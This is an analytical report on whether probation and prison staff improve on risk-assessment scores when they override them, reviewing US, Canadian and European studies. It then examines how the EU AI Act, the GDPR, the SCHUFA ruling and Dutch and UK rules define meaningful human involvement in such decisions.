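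Overrides also affected some groups far more than others. In the smaller federal study, officers overrode the risk level of 77% of people convicted of sexual offences and 5% of those convicted of drug offences. In the larger study, white people made up 35% of the caseload but 54% of those with overrides. This gap comes largely from the sexual offence policy, since 68% of the people it affected were white. White people were also overrepresented among discretionary overrides, at 44%.

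Federal policy now requires officers to wait for a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level to someone convicted of a sexual offence.

### Ontario, Ohio and a meta-analysis

The Canadian evidence is similar. Orton and colleagues examined the records of 40,539 people in Ontario whom staff had assessed with the province's version of the Level of Service Inventory, a widely used questionnaire about criminal history and personal problems. Staff overrode the resulting risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. Override rates varied with gender, race and type of offence. The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

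*An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), Orton's master's thesis on the same data, found that staff raised the levels of people convicted of sexual offences particularly often. For people convicted of violent or sexual offences, the original levels predicted reoffending in general significantly better than the changed levels did. For people convicted of other offences, the two predicted it about equally well. Overrides therefore reduced accuracy mainly in cases that sounded serious, which fits the American results.

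In *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, McCafferty (2017) tested overrides of a tool for young people in Ohio. The sample was 11,008 after weighting, and staff had changed the risk level in 7% of cases, with differences between counties. The original levels predicted reoffending better than the changed ones, but according to Cohen and colleagues, who review the study, the difference was not statistically significant. Because 93% of levels were unchanged, even very good or very bad overrides would hardly affect predictive accuracy across the whole sample. The Ohio result is therefore weak evidence either way on whether overrides are harmful.

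Override practice varies widely across smaller Canadian studies. Cohen and colleagues cite one by Schmidt and others in which staff overrode the risk levels of 74% of young people who had committed sexual offences and 42% of those who had committed other offences. Every override raised the risk level, and the changed levels predicted less accurately than the original ones.

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that analysed people with overrides separately, the average AUC was 0.674 before the override (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) and 0.593 after it (0.540 to 0.646). The review concludes that overrides are frequent, do not improve prediction and in many cases seem to make it worse.

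Ties probably make this average overstate the harm, as they do in the larger federal study. The conclusion that overrides do not help is better supported, since studies that compare levels across a whole caseload also reach it.

Some of the researchers had a financial or professional stake in the tools. Wormith, who co-wrote the Ontario study, received royalties from a related version of the questionnaire, and Lowenkamp had helped test the PCRA before he co-wrote the larger federal study. But Cohen and Lowenkamp worked for the office that administers the federal courts, so they were criticising a practice of their own system. The arrest rates in the smaller federal study are simple enough that a preference for the tool is unlikely to have produced them.

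### Too few downward changes to judge

The Government of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* cites a suggested standard that overrides should change between 5% and 15% of risk levels, with half the changes going up and half down. The federal rate of 10.6% is within that range, but officers raised about 100 risk levels for each one they lowered. In Ontario, the ratio was about 16 to one.

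An exact balance between upward and downward overrides is unlikely, because staff can't lower someone who is already at the lowest level. But about 30% of people in the larger federal study started at moderate or high risk, and some of them must have been safer than their scores indicated. Cohen and colleagues report that officers lowered only 33 of the roughly 22,000 people at high risk.

The few downward changes seem to have been good ones. Of the 175 people whom federal officers lowered to low risk, 9.7% had a new arrest within two years. The rate was 20.6% for people who started at low/moderate and received a discretionary override, which was nearly always upward. In the smaller federal study, officers lowered 62 people from low/moderate to low, and 6.5% had a new arrest within a year, compared with 10.9% of those who stayed at low/moderate. Less supervision could explain these low rates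 only if supervision itself causes arrests, for example because officers notice more.

These results are based on 17 arrests in one study and four in the other. They may also be good because lowering a level is hard to justify, so officers did it only in obvious cases. A Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018), which Cohen and colleagues also review, had less encouraging results. Staff overrode 237 of 3,646 levels, 144 of them downward, but the AUC among people with overrides fell. Lowering levels more often would not necessarily work as well as the rare downward changes did in the federal system.

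### Did closer supervision prevent the offences?

An officer could object that the follow-up studies count an override as a mistake when the extra supervision and treatment it led to prevented reoffending. For example, she might raise a man's rating to high risk because she can see that he is dangerous, and he might not reoffend because she then sees him three times a month instead of once and gets him into treatment.

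Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% whether they grouped people by original or changed level. This does not answer the objection, because both figures describe the same 27,480 people and would be equal even if supervision had prevented thousands of offences.

The smaller study answers this better. Officers supervised people according to their new level, as the table of contacts shows, and the probation office paid for treatment for 55% of low-risk people with overrides, against 10% of other low-risk people. But people who started at high risk had about as many contacts as the low-risk people whom officers raised, and still had an arrest rate of 32%. If the two groups had been equally dangerous, supervision would have had to prevent nearly nine in ten arrests among the people who were raised while leaving the rate for those who started at high risk at 32%.

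A more modest version of the objection is harder to dismiss, but it is still more likely that there was little extra risk for supervision to remove. The officers might have picted out low-risk people with a 6% chance of arrest, and supervision might have cut it to 4%. But the same kind of coincidence would have had to happen at low/moderate and moderate, with supervision each time removing almost exactly the extra risk that officers had spotted. In England, the comparison of judged harm levels with a calculated score gave the same AUCs for people whose sentences involved no supervision, which also counts against the objection.

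Supervision can also increase arrests. An officer who sees someone more often may discover more offences, and McCafferty cites research suggesting that treating young people as riskier than they are can make them more likely to offend. Either effect would make an unnecessary override look justified. But the federal studies did not count breaches of conditions as reoffending, so some dangerous people whom officers sent back to prison may have been counted as successes.

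Matching people on their recorded characteristics can't settle this. In the larger federal study, Cohen and colleagues paired 25,180 people who had overrides with people who had similar scores, ages and backgrounds but no override. The odds of arrest were 57% lower for those with overrides. However, the statistical model compared people at the same final level, so people raised to the high level were compared with people who had scored at that level. The result mostly repeats the finding that people who were moved up did not behave like others at their new level, and it can't show what would have happened to them with less supervision.

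A service could test whether discretionary upward overrides identify real danger by letting only a random half of them take effect. If officers had identified real danger and supervision reduced it, the people left at their original level would offend more than others with the same score. Few services would accept such a trial for people they believed might kill someone, but it would be easier to defend for moves of a single level, such as from low to low/moderate.

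### Likelihood and severity

Another objection is that officers raise risk levels because an offence would be very serious, whether or not it is likely. A man with a 4% chance of committing rape may deserve more attention than one with a 30% chance of shoplifting. In a study that measures any arrest, ranking the first man higher would count as an error.

The figures for violence in the smaller federal study give this objection little support. Violent offences included homicide, kidnapping, rape, robbery and assault. Low-risk people whom officers raised to high had a violent arrest rate of 0.6%, the same as those who stayed at low. The only visible difference was at low/moderate, where the rate was 2.7% for those raised to high and 2.2% for those who stayed. Among 1,157 people, that is about six extra arrests, which could be due to chance.

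The test is still rough. Only about eight of the low-risk people raised to high had an arrest for violence, a category in which a punch counts the same as a murder. A year is also a short time to detect sexual offences, which were the reason for most of the moves to high.

The Ontario thesis is the best support for the objection. For people convicted of violent or sexual offences, the changed levels predicted new sexual offences slightly better than the original ones did, but predicted everything else worse. The difference was not statistically significant, and *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* warns against drawing a clear message from it. Still, one would expect this result if staff knew something about sexual risk that a general questionnaire missed.

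Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCRA predicts general and violent reoffending among people convicted of sexual offences, and that many of them have lower arrest rates than the rest of the caseload. These are good reasons not to treat everyone in this group as likely to reoffend, but they don't show whether the tool can identify the few who will commit another sexual offence. A specialised tool would suit that purpose better than a blanket override.

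The federal policy was also partly a precaution. It recommended classifying people convicted of sexual offences as high risk while the officer investigated, then lowering the level for those who turned out not to need it. Both studies used the override recorded with the first assessment, so they may have counted some temporary precautions as forecasts. This weakens the case that officers had misjudged these people. But the low-risk people raised to high still received about three times as many contacts, which left officers less time for everyone else.

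If staff override a score because a new offence would be severe, the service could record severity separately from likelihood, as England and Wales do. On a single scale, "high" could mean either that reoffending is likely or that it would be serious, so researchers can't test either judgement properly.

### Studies in which the final judgement did better

The strongest evidence for human judgement comes from forensic psychiatry and from research on structured professional judgement. Much of that research uses the HCR-20, a list of 20 factors about a patient's history, present mental state and future circumstances. Clinicians rate each factor, then judge the risk of violence as low, moderate or high. Researchers can also add up the ratings and compare the total with the clinician's final judgement.

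*Risk assessment the value of structured professional judgements* followed 107 patients discharged from a Danish forensic unit in 2001 and 2002 for an average of 5.6 years. The final judgement predicted violent reoffending better than the summed score did. The sample is small, but the study provides the kind of European evidence that the override studies lack, with proven offences over a long follow-up.

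Research in a Dutch forensic hospital suggests that the accuracy of risk ratings depends on who makes them and whether they are made alone or by agreement. Researchers, treatment supervisors and group leaders each rated 127 male patients with the HCR-20, then discussed their ratings until they agreed. The supervisors predicted violence during treatment as well as the researchers did, while the group leaders did worse. The agreed rating was the best predictor.

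*Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* found that final judgements also predicted violence among 100 patients released into the community after a court had found them not guilty because of a mental disorder. Two raters agreed reasonably well on the final level, with a weighted kappa of 0.61. (Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between low and high as worse than one between low and moderate.)

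Beyond these studies, there is less evidence for structured judgement than its popularity suggests. Orton and colleagues note that several meta-analyses of structured judgement tools tested the summed ratings, although clinicians are not supposed to add the ratings up. A meta-analysis of clinicians' final judgements, in Chevalier's unpublished 2017 doctoral dissertation, found that they did predict reoffending, but this does not show that they predict it better than a score does.

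These results are compatible with the override studies. The sum of the HCR-20 ratings is fairly easy to outperform, because it gives every factor the same weight, however strongly that factor is linked to violence. The PCRA's cut-offs and England's violence score, by contrast, came from data on reoffending. The English score also ranked people better than staff judgements of harm level did, so structured judgement does not always outperform a formula built for prediction.

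Hospital staff may also have more useful information to add, because they can watch a patient for months. The Dutch raters had to defend their views to colleagues who had rated the same man. Federal supervisors approve each override, but that is a much weaker check than rating the case independently.

The other difference is that clinicians using the HCR-20 weigh the same factors for every patient, while officers considering an override have already done that, have seen the result, and are looking for a reason to change it. They are most likely to look when a case worries them, and the reasons federal officers gave show that they will often find one the tool has already counted. In the Catalan experiment, by contrast, people used the algorithm to revise their own estimates, and their ranking generally improved.

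Whether a judgement is structured seems to matter more than whether the final decision comes from a person or a formula. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 judgements, found that the total scores of risk tools predicted violence and reoffending in general significantly better than unstructured judgement. It did not test overrides, but an override that an officer can make for any reason is closer to unstructured judgement than the HCR-20 is.

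Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise against banning overrides. They think officers who could not override the PCRA might supervise low-risk people too closely anyway, or change the answers until the tool gave the level they wanted. The Catalan validator who checked the coding whenever she disliked a result shows that this concern is realistic. Cohen and colleagues recommend using overrides sparingly, and cite tool developers' suggestions that staff change no more than 10% of levels, or perhaps only 2% to 3%. These limits are rules of thumb, and nobody has calculated the best rate.

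### Very little European follow-up

Few European studies have checked overridden risk levels against later reoffending. In one, *The Use of the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory*, Vaswani (2014) examined more than 1,100 assessments of young people in Scotland, made with a questionnaire designed for ages 12 to 17. The tool predicted reoffending well for both boys and girls, but was often less accurate when practitioners used the override. Vaswani called for research into how practitioners applied their judgement.

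The Scottish result agrees with the North American ones, but it concerns teenagers and a tool from the same family as Ontario's, so it is weak evidence about adult prisoners in Catalonia or people on probation in the Netherlands. The Danish and Dutch hospital studies are also European, but their clinicians were not changing a risk level calculated by a formula.

European overrides could turn out differently. The American results depend heavily on a policy that moved most people convicted of sexual offences to the top level, and Catalan validators and their managers describe no such rule. Dutch officers depart from OxRec in about 22% of cases, twice the federal override rate, so their departures probably include many ordinary disagreements as well as the alarming cases. But officers in all these systems have the same reason to raise levels too often, because they fear blame.

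The Catalan prison service could test whether overrides improve prediction by using the calculated level, the validated level and later incidents for each assessment. The audit of RisCanvi tested only the calculated levels. If validators changed 5% of the roughly 15,000 assessments in a year, there would be about 750 overrides to examine. A useful study would compare people with the same calculated level whose level validators raised, lowered or left unchanged.

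## When European law counts a risk decision as made by a person

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit an offence solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using their personal data, for example to predict their behaviour. If an assessment of reoffending risk also has some other basis, the Act allows the system but classes it as high-risk and requires testing, documentation and human oversight. Whether a service may use its risk tool can therefore depend on whether a probation officer makes a real assessment of her own.

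### Why OxRec escapes the profiling ban

The Dutch justice inspectorate, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, classed OxRec as high-risk rather than banned because the officer makes the final risk assessment and does not base it on profiling alone. Officers also use files, interviews and the RISC questionnaire. The inspectorate thought that OxRec looked at first sight like a banned system, because it predicts offending by profiling.

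The inspectorate's reading fits the Act better than a stricter one that would apply the ban to the tool's own calculation. Under the stricter reading, no officer could make OxRec lawful, because it uses only a person's characteristics and record. But the Act lists tools for predicting reoffending among its high-risk systems, and that entry would be almost empty if the Act banned every formula that works from personal data. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) share the inspectorate's reading in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* and add that OxRec would be a banned practice without human intervention.

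Neither explains how much the officer has to contribute. The inspectorate accepts her role as enough to avoid the ban, but warns in the same report that automation bias and anchoring may keep her intervention from being meaningful. Both findings can be right only if an officer can avoid the ban without intervening meaningfully. Dutch officers depart from OxRec in about 22% of cases, so it would be hard to argue that their advice as a whole rests solely on profiling. That argument would be easier to make about an officer who read every file and then copied every score.

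For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it in any particular case. This requirement mainly concerns how developers design the system, so an officer who has these abilities but never uses them would not, by herself, put the system in breach.

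Officers who use OxRec have only some of these abilities. They can reject its risk level, but they can't see its weights and have had too little training to interpret its result properly.

### Is a regression formula artificial intelligence?

These duties apply only if OxRec is an AI system. The Dutch probation service told the inspectorate that OxRec was not one, because it does not keep learning from new cases. That argument is weak because the Act's definition covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment, which makes adapting optional. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that most machine-learning systems in use today don't adapt after deployment either.

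The harder part of the definition is inference, meaning that the system works out from its input how to produce a prediction or other output. Read literally, this would include a pocket calculator, so the Act's preamble adds that inference must go beyond basic data processing. The inspectorate reasoned that OxRec meets this requirement because its developers trained it on records of Swedish prisoners whose later offending they knew. They used those records to fit a formula linking prisoners' characteristics to reoffending, which is how supervised machine learning works.

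Bijlsma and colleagues call this convincing at first sight and then raise two possible objections. European Commission guidelines exclude very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that this exclusion probably does not cover OxRec, because no rule of thumb could reproduce its results.

Bijlsma and colleagues consider the other objection more important. OxRec uses a type of regression that dates from the 1970s. Researchers choose the factors and decide how they fit together, and the computer only calculates the weights. A neural network, by contrast, can find from the data that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. One could therefore call OxRec statistics and the neural network AI. But naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed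 structure, and computer scientists usually call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that the label depends partly on who is using the method and what for. OxRec's purpose is to predict what individuals will do, and predictions are among the outputs listed in the Act's definition.

The inspectorate decided that the three Dutch tools for sexual offending were not AI systems, because people had devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues find this distinction unconvincing, because the exception for human-made rules seems to cover simple operations, such as searching a database for last month's customers, and these tools are also based on statistical research. The inspectorate's own appendix supports their view. According to the appendix, the developers of the STATIC-99R found the factors most closely linked to sexual reoffending and gave each a fixed number of points.

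The table applies the competing readings to those tools and to two of the RisCanvi formulas. No court or regulator has ruled on the RisCanvi formulas.

| Formula | Source of the weights | Inspectorate's approach | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec | Regression on Swedish records | AI system | AI system | Not AI |
| STATIC-99R | Points people gave to factors linked to reoffending | Not AI | AI system | Not AI |
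| RisCanvi, general reoffending | Probably a statistical analysis of past cases | AI system | AI system | Not AI |
| RisCanvi, violent reoffending | Points that experts chose | Not AI | Possibly, as an expert system | Not AI |

Under the inspectorate's approach, a Catalan validator would have a legal right to proper oversight of one risk level on her screen but not of the one beside it, although both come from the same 43 answers. Dutch officers would get the Act's protection against automation bias for OxRec but not for the sexual offending tools, whose results they match more often. The Act would not cover a tool that staff score on paper, because its definition of an AI system requires a machine.

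Bijlsma and colleagues don't choose between the broad and narrow readings. The broad reading could turn the Act into a law on statistics, with consequences for schools, lenders and hospitals that legislators probably never intended. The narrow reading would remove protection in a field that the Act expressly classifies as high-risk. They say only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, since the Commission's guidelines are not binding. One of the group, Kempes, works for the Dutch institute for forensic psychiatry and psychology, a field that relies on statistical tests a broad reading might cover. Kempes may therefore have a reason to prefer the narrow reading, but the article presents the case for the broad one in full.

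### When the duties begin

The profiling ban has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for tools of this kind.

Existing systems in public use have longer to comply. The inspectorate calculates that the probation service must meet most of the requirements for OxRec from 2 August 2030, because the tool was already in use. By then, officers could have worked with it for 12 years, apart from the current pause. But if the service significantly redesigned OxRec after the general duties had begun, those duties would apply to the new version immediately.

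### A score that is already a decision

Data protection law offers another way to challenge a score, whether or not the formula is AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court has made it much less certain that a service can avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision.

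*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

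The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the woman an explanation, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Dutch probation has a similar chain, because the OxRec score reaches the court in the officer's report. How strongly the judge relies on the score may then matter most, and the officers' 78% agreement rate does not measure that. The Dutch case differs from SCHUFA in that the officer adds her own judgement before the report reaches the court, and OxRec's formula is public, so the person assessed can in principle find out how it works.

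Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counts as a decision because the German court found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A prison service could calculate the same figure, the share of high-risk prisoners it refuses leave, but that figure alone could be misleading. Suppose one board refuses 95% of both high-risk and low-risk applicants, while another refuses 95% of high-risk applicants and 20% of low-risk ones. Both boards have the same figure for high-risk applicants, but only the second board's decisions vary with the score, and perhaps only because of the facts behind it.

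### The rules for criminal justice

The SCHUFA judgment interprets the GDPR, which does not cover most police, court and prison work. A separate EU law, Directive 2016/680, governs personal data handled by law enforcement and judicial authorities, and each country implements it through its own legislation (*Netherlands Data Protection & Privacy*, 2025). Article 11 of the directive also prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A national law can authorise such decisions if it gives people at least the right to human intervention.

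The two prohibitions are so similar that a court could well apply the SCHUFA reasoning to a prison. But the judges in that case did not consider the directive, and prisons are more likely than banks to have a law that authorises what they do.

Whether the GDPR or the directive applies depends on the organisation and its task. The inspectorate applied the GDPR to the three Dutch probation organisations and found that they had broken it by never carrying out the required assessment of the tools' privacy risks. A prison that uses personal data to carry out a sentence normally comes under the directive.

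### What the Dutch authority means by meaningful

Neither prohibition defines how much a person must do before a decision stops being automated. The Dutch data protection authority gives the fullest answer, in advice on government systems that select people for checks (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). It wrote that the official who intervenes must be able to judge whether the selection is right in the individual case. The official therefore has to know how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision.

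The authority later developed this into general guidance. The draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on court rulings, research and the experience of the authority's staff. It covered both the GDPR and the directive and distinguished substantive from symbolic oversight, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* (2025). Its four chapters dealt with human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. The final version of July 2025 requires the assessor to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

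Dutch officers do well on that last requirement because the RISC covers much more than OxRec's questions, but they do badly on understanding the tool. Some Catalan validators may have the opposite problem, because they know the form well but may never have spoken to the prisoner at length. The guidance is more useful than simply requiring a "human in the loop" because it helps distinguish between these weaknesses.

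### The Council of Europe and the United Kingdom

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation on AI in prisons and probation in October 2024. It is the only one of these texts written specifically for these services. It says technology should assist staff, not replace them, and its principles include a right to human review of decisions. The recommendation is not binding, so a prisoner could cite it but could not win a case on it alone. It also covers "related digital technologies", so the dispute over whether OxRec is AI matters much less here.

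The United Kingdom belongs to the Council of Europe but has left the EU, so the AI Act does not govern British probation. The main rules are in the Data Protection Act 2018, which has a separate part for law enforcement and was amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

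British law is less strict than EU law about significant automated decisions. A British authority may generally make them if it informs the person and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

The judged harm level in England and Wales should count as a human decision under this test, because the assessor has to set it herself and record her reasons. Automatically excluding everyone with a CSRP above 6.9% from a programme would not count as one, even if an officer had typed in all the answers.

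### Could the law set an agreement rate?

None of these laws or guidelines sets a numerical threshold. The German court's "almost all cases" comes closest, but it was a finding about one credit agency's clients, and the judges did not turn it into a general rule. UK ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could in theory introduce a threshold.

An upper limit on how often officers agree with the tool would fail the wrong services, though it would be easy to check. Suppose the limit were 90%. In one service, officers judge 1,000 cases before opening the tool, and their risk level matches its result in 950. They keep all their judgements, so the service fails the test even though the tool changed nothing. In another service, officers form no view of their own. That service passes because they accept 900 scores and raise the other 100, chosen at random.

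A limit would also encourage staff to override scores just to meet it, and the North American follow-up studies suggest that such overrides would not improve predictions. It would miss staff who adjust the assessment answers instead of overriding the score. The rate also covers only the officer's decision, so it could not detect a judge who ignores the officer's reasoning and reads only the percentage.

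A better rule would require services to have officers judge a random sample of cases before seeing the score, and to publish how often officers then changed their judgment to match it and whether this raised or lowered the risk rating. Services could also use training cases with deliberately wrong scores to test whether officers notice errors, since noticing them is close to what Article 14 is meant to make possible.

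Even then, someone would have to decide how often officers can defer to the score before it is too much, and accuracy and legality could conflict. If a tool predicted better than the officers, they would be right to follow it in most disagreements. But the more consistently they did so, the stronger the argument under SCHUFA that the score was the decision, and that the service needed a law to authorise it.
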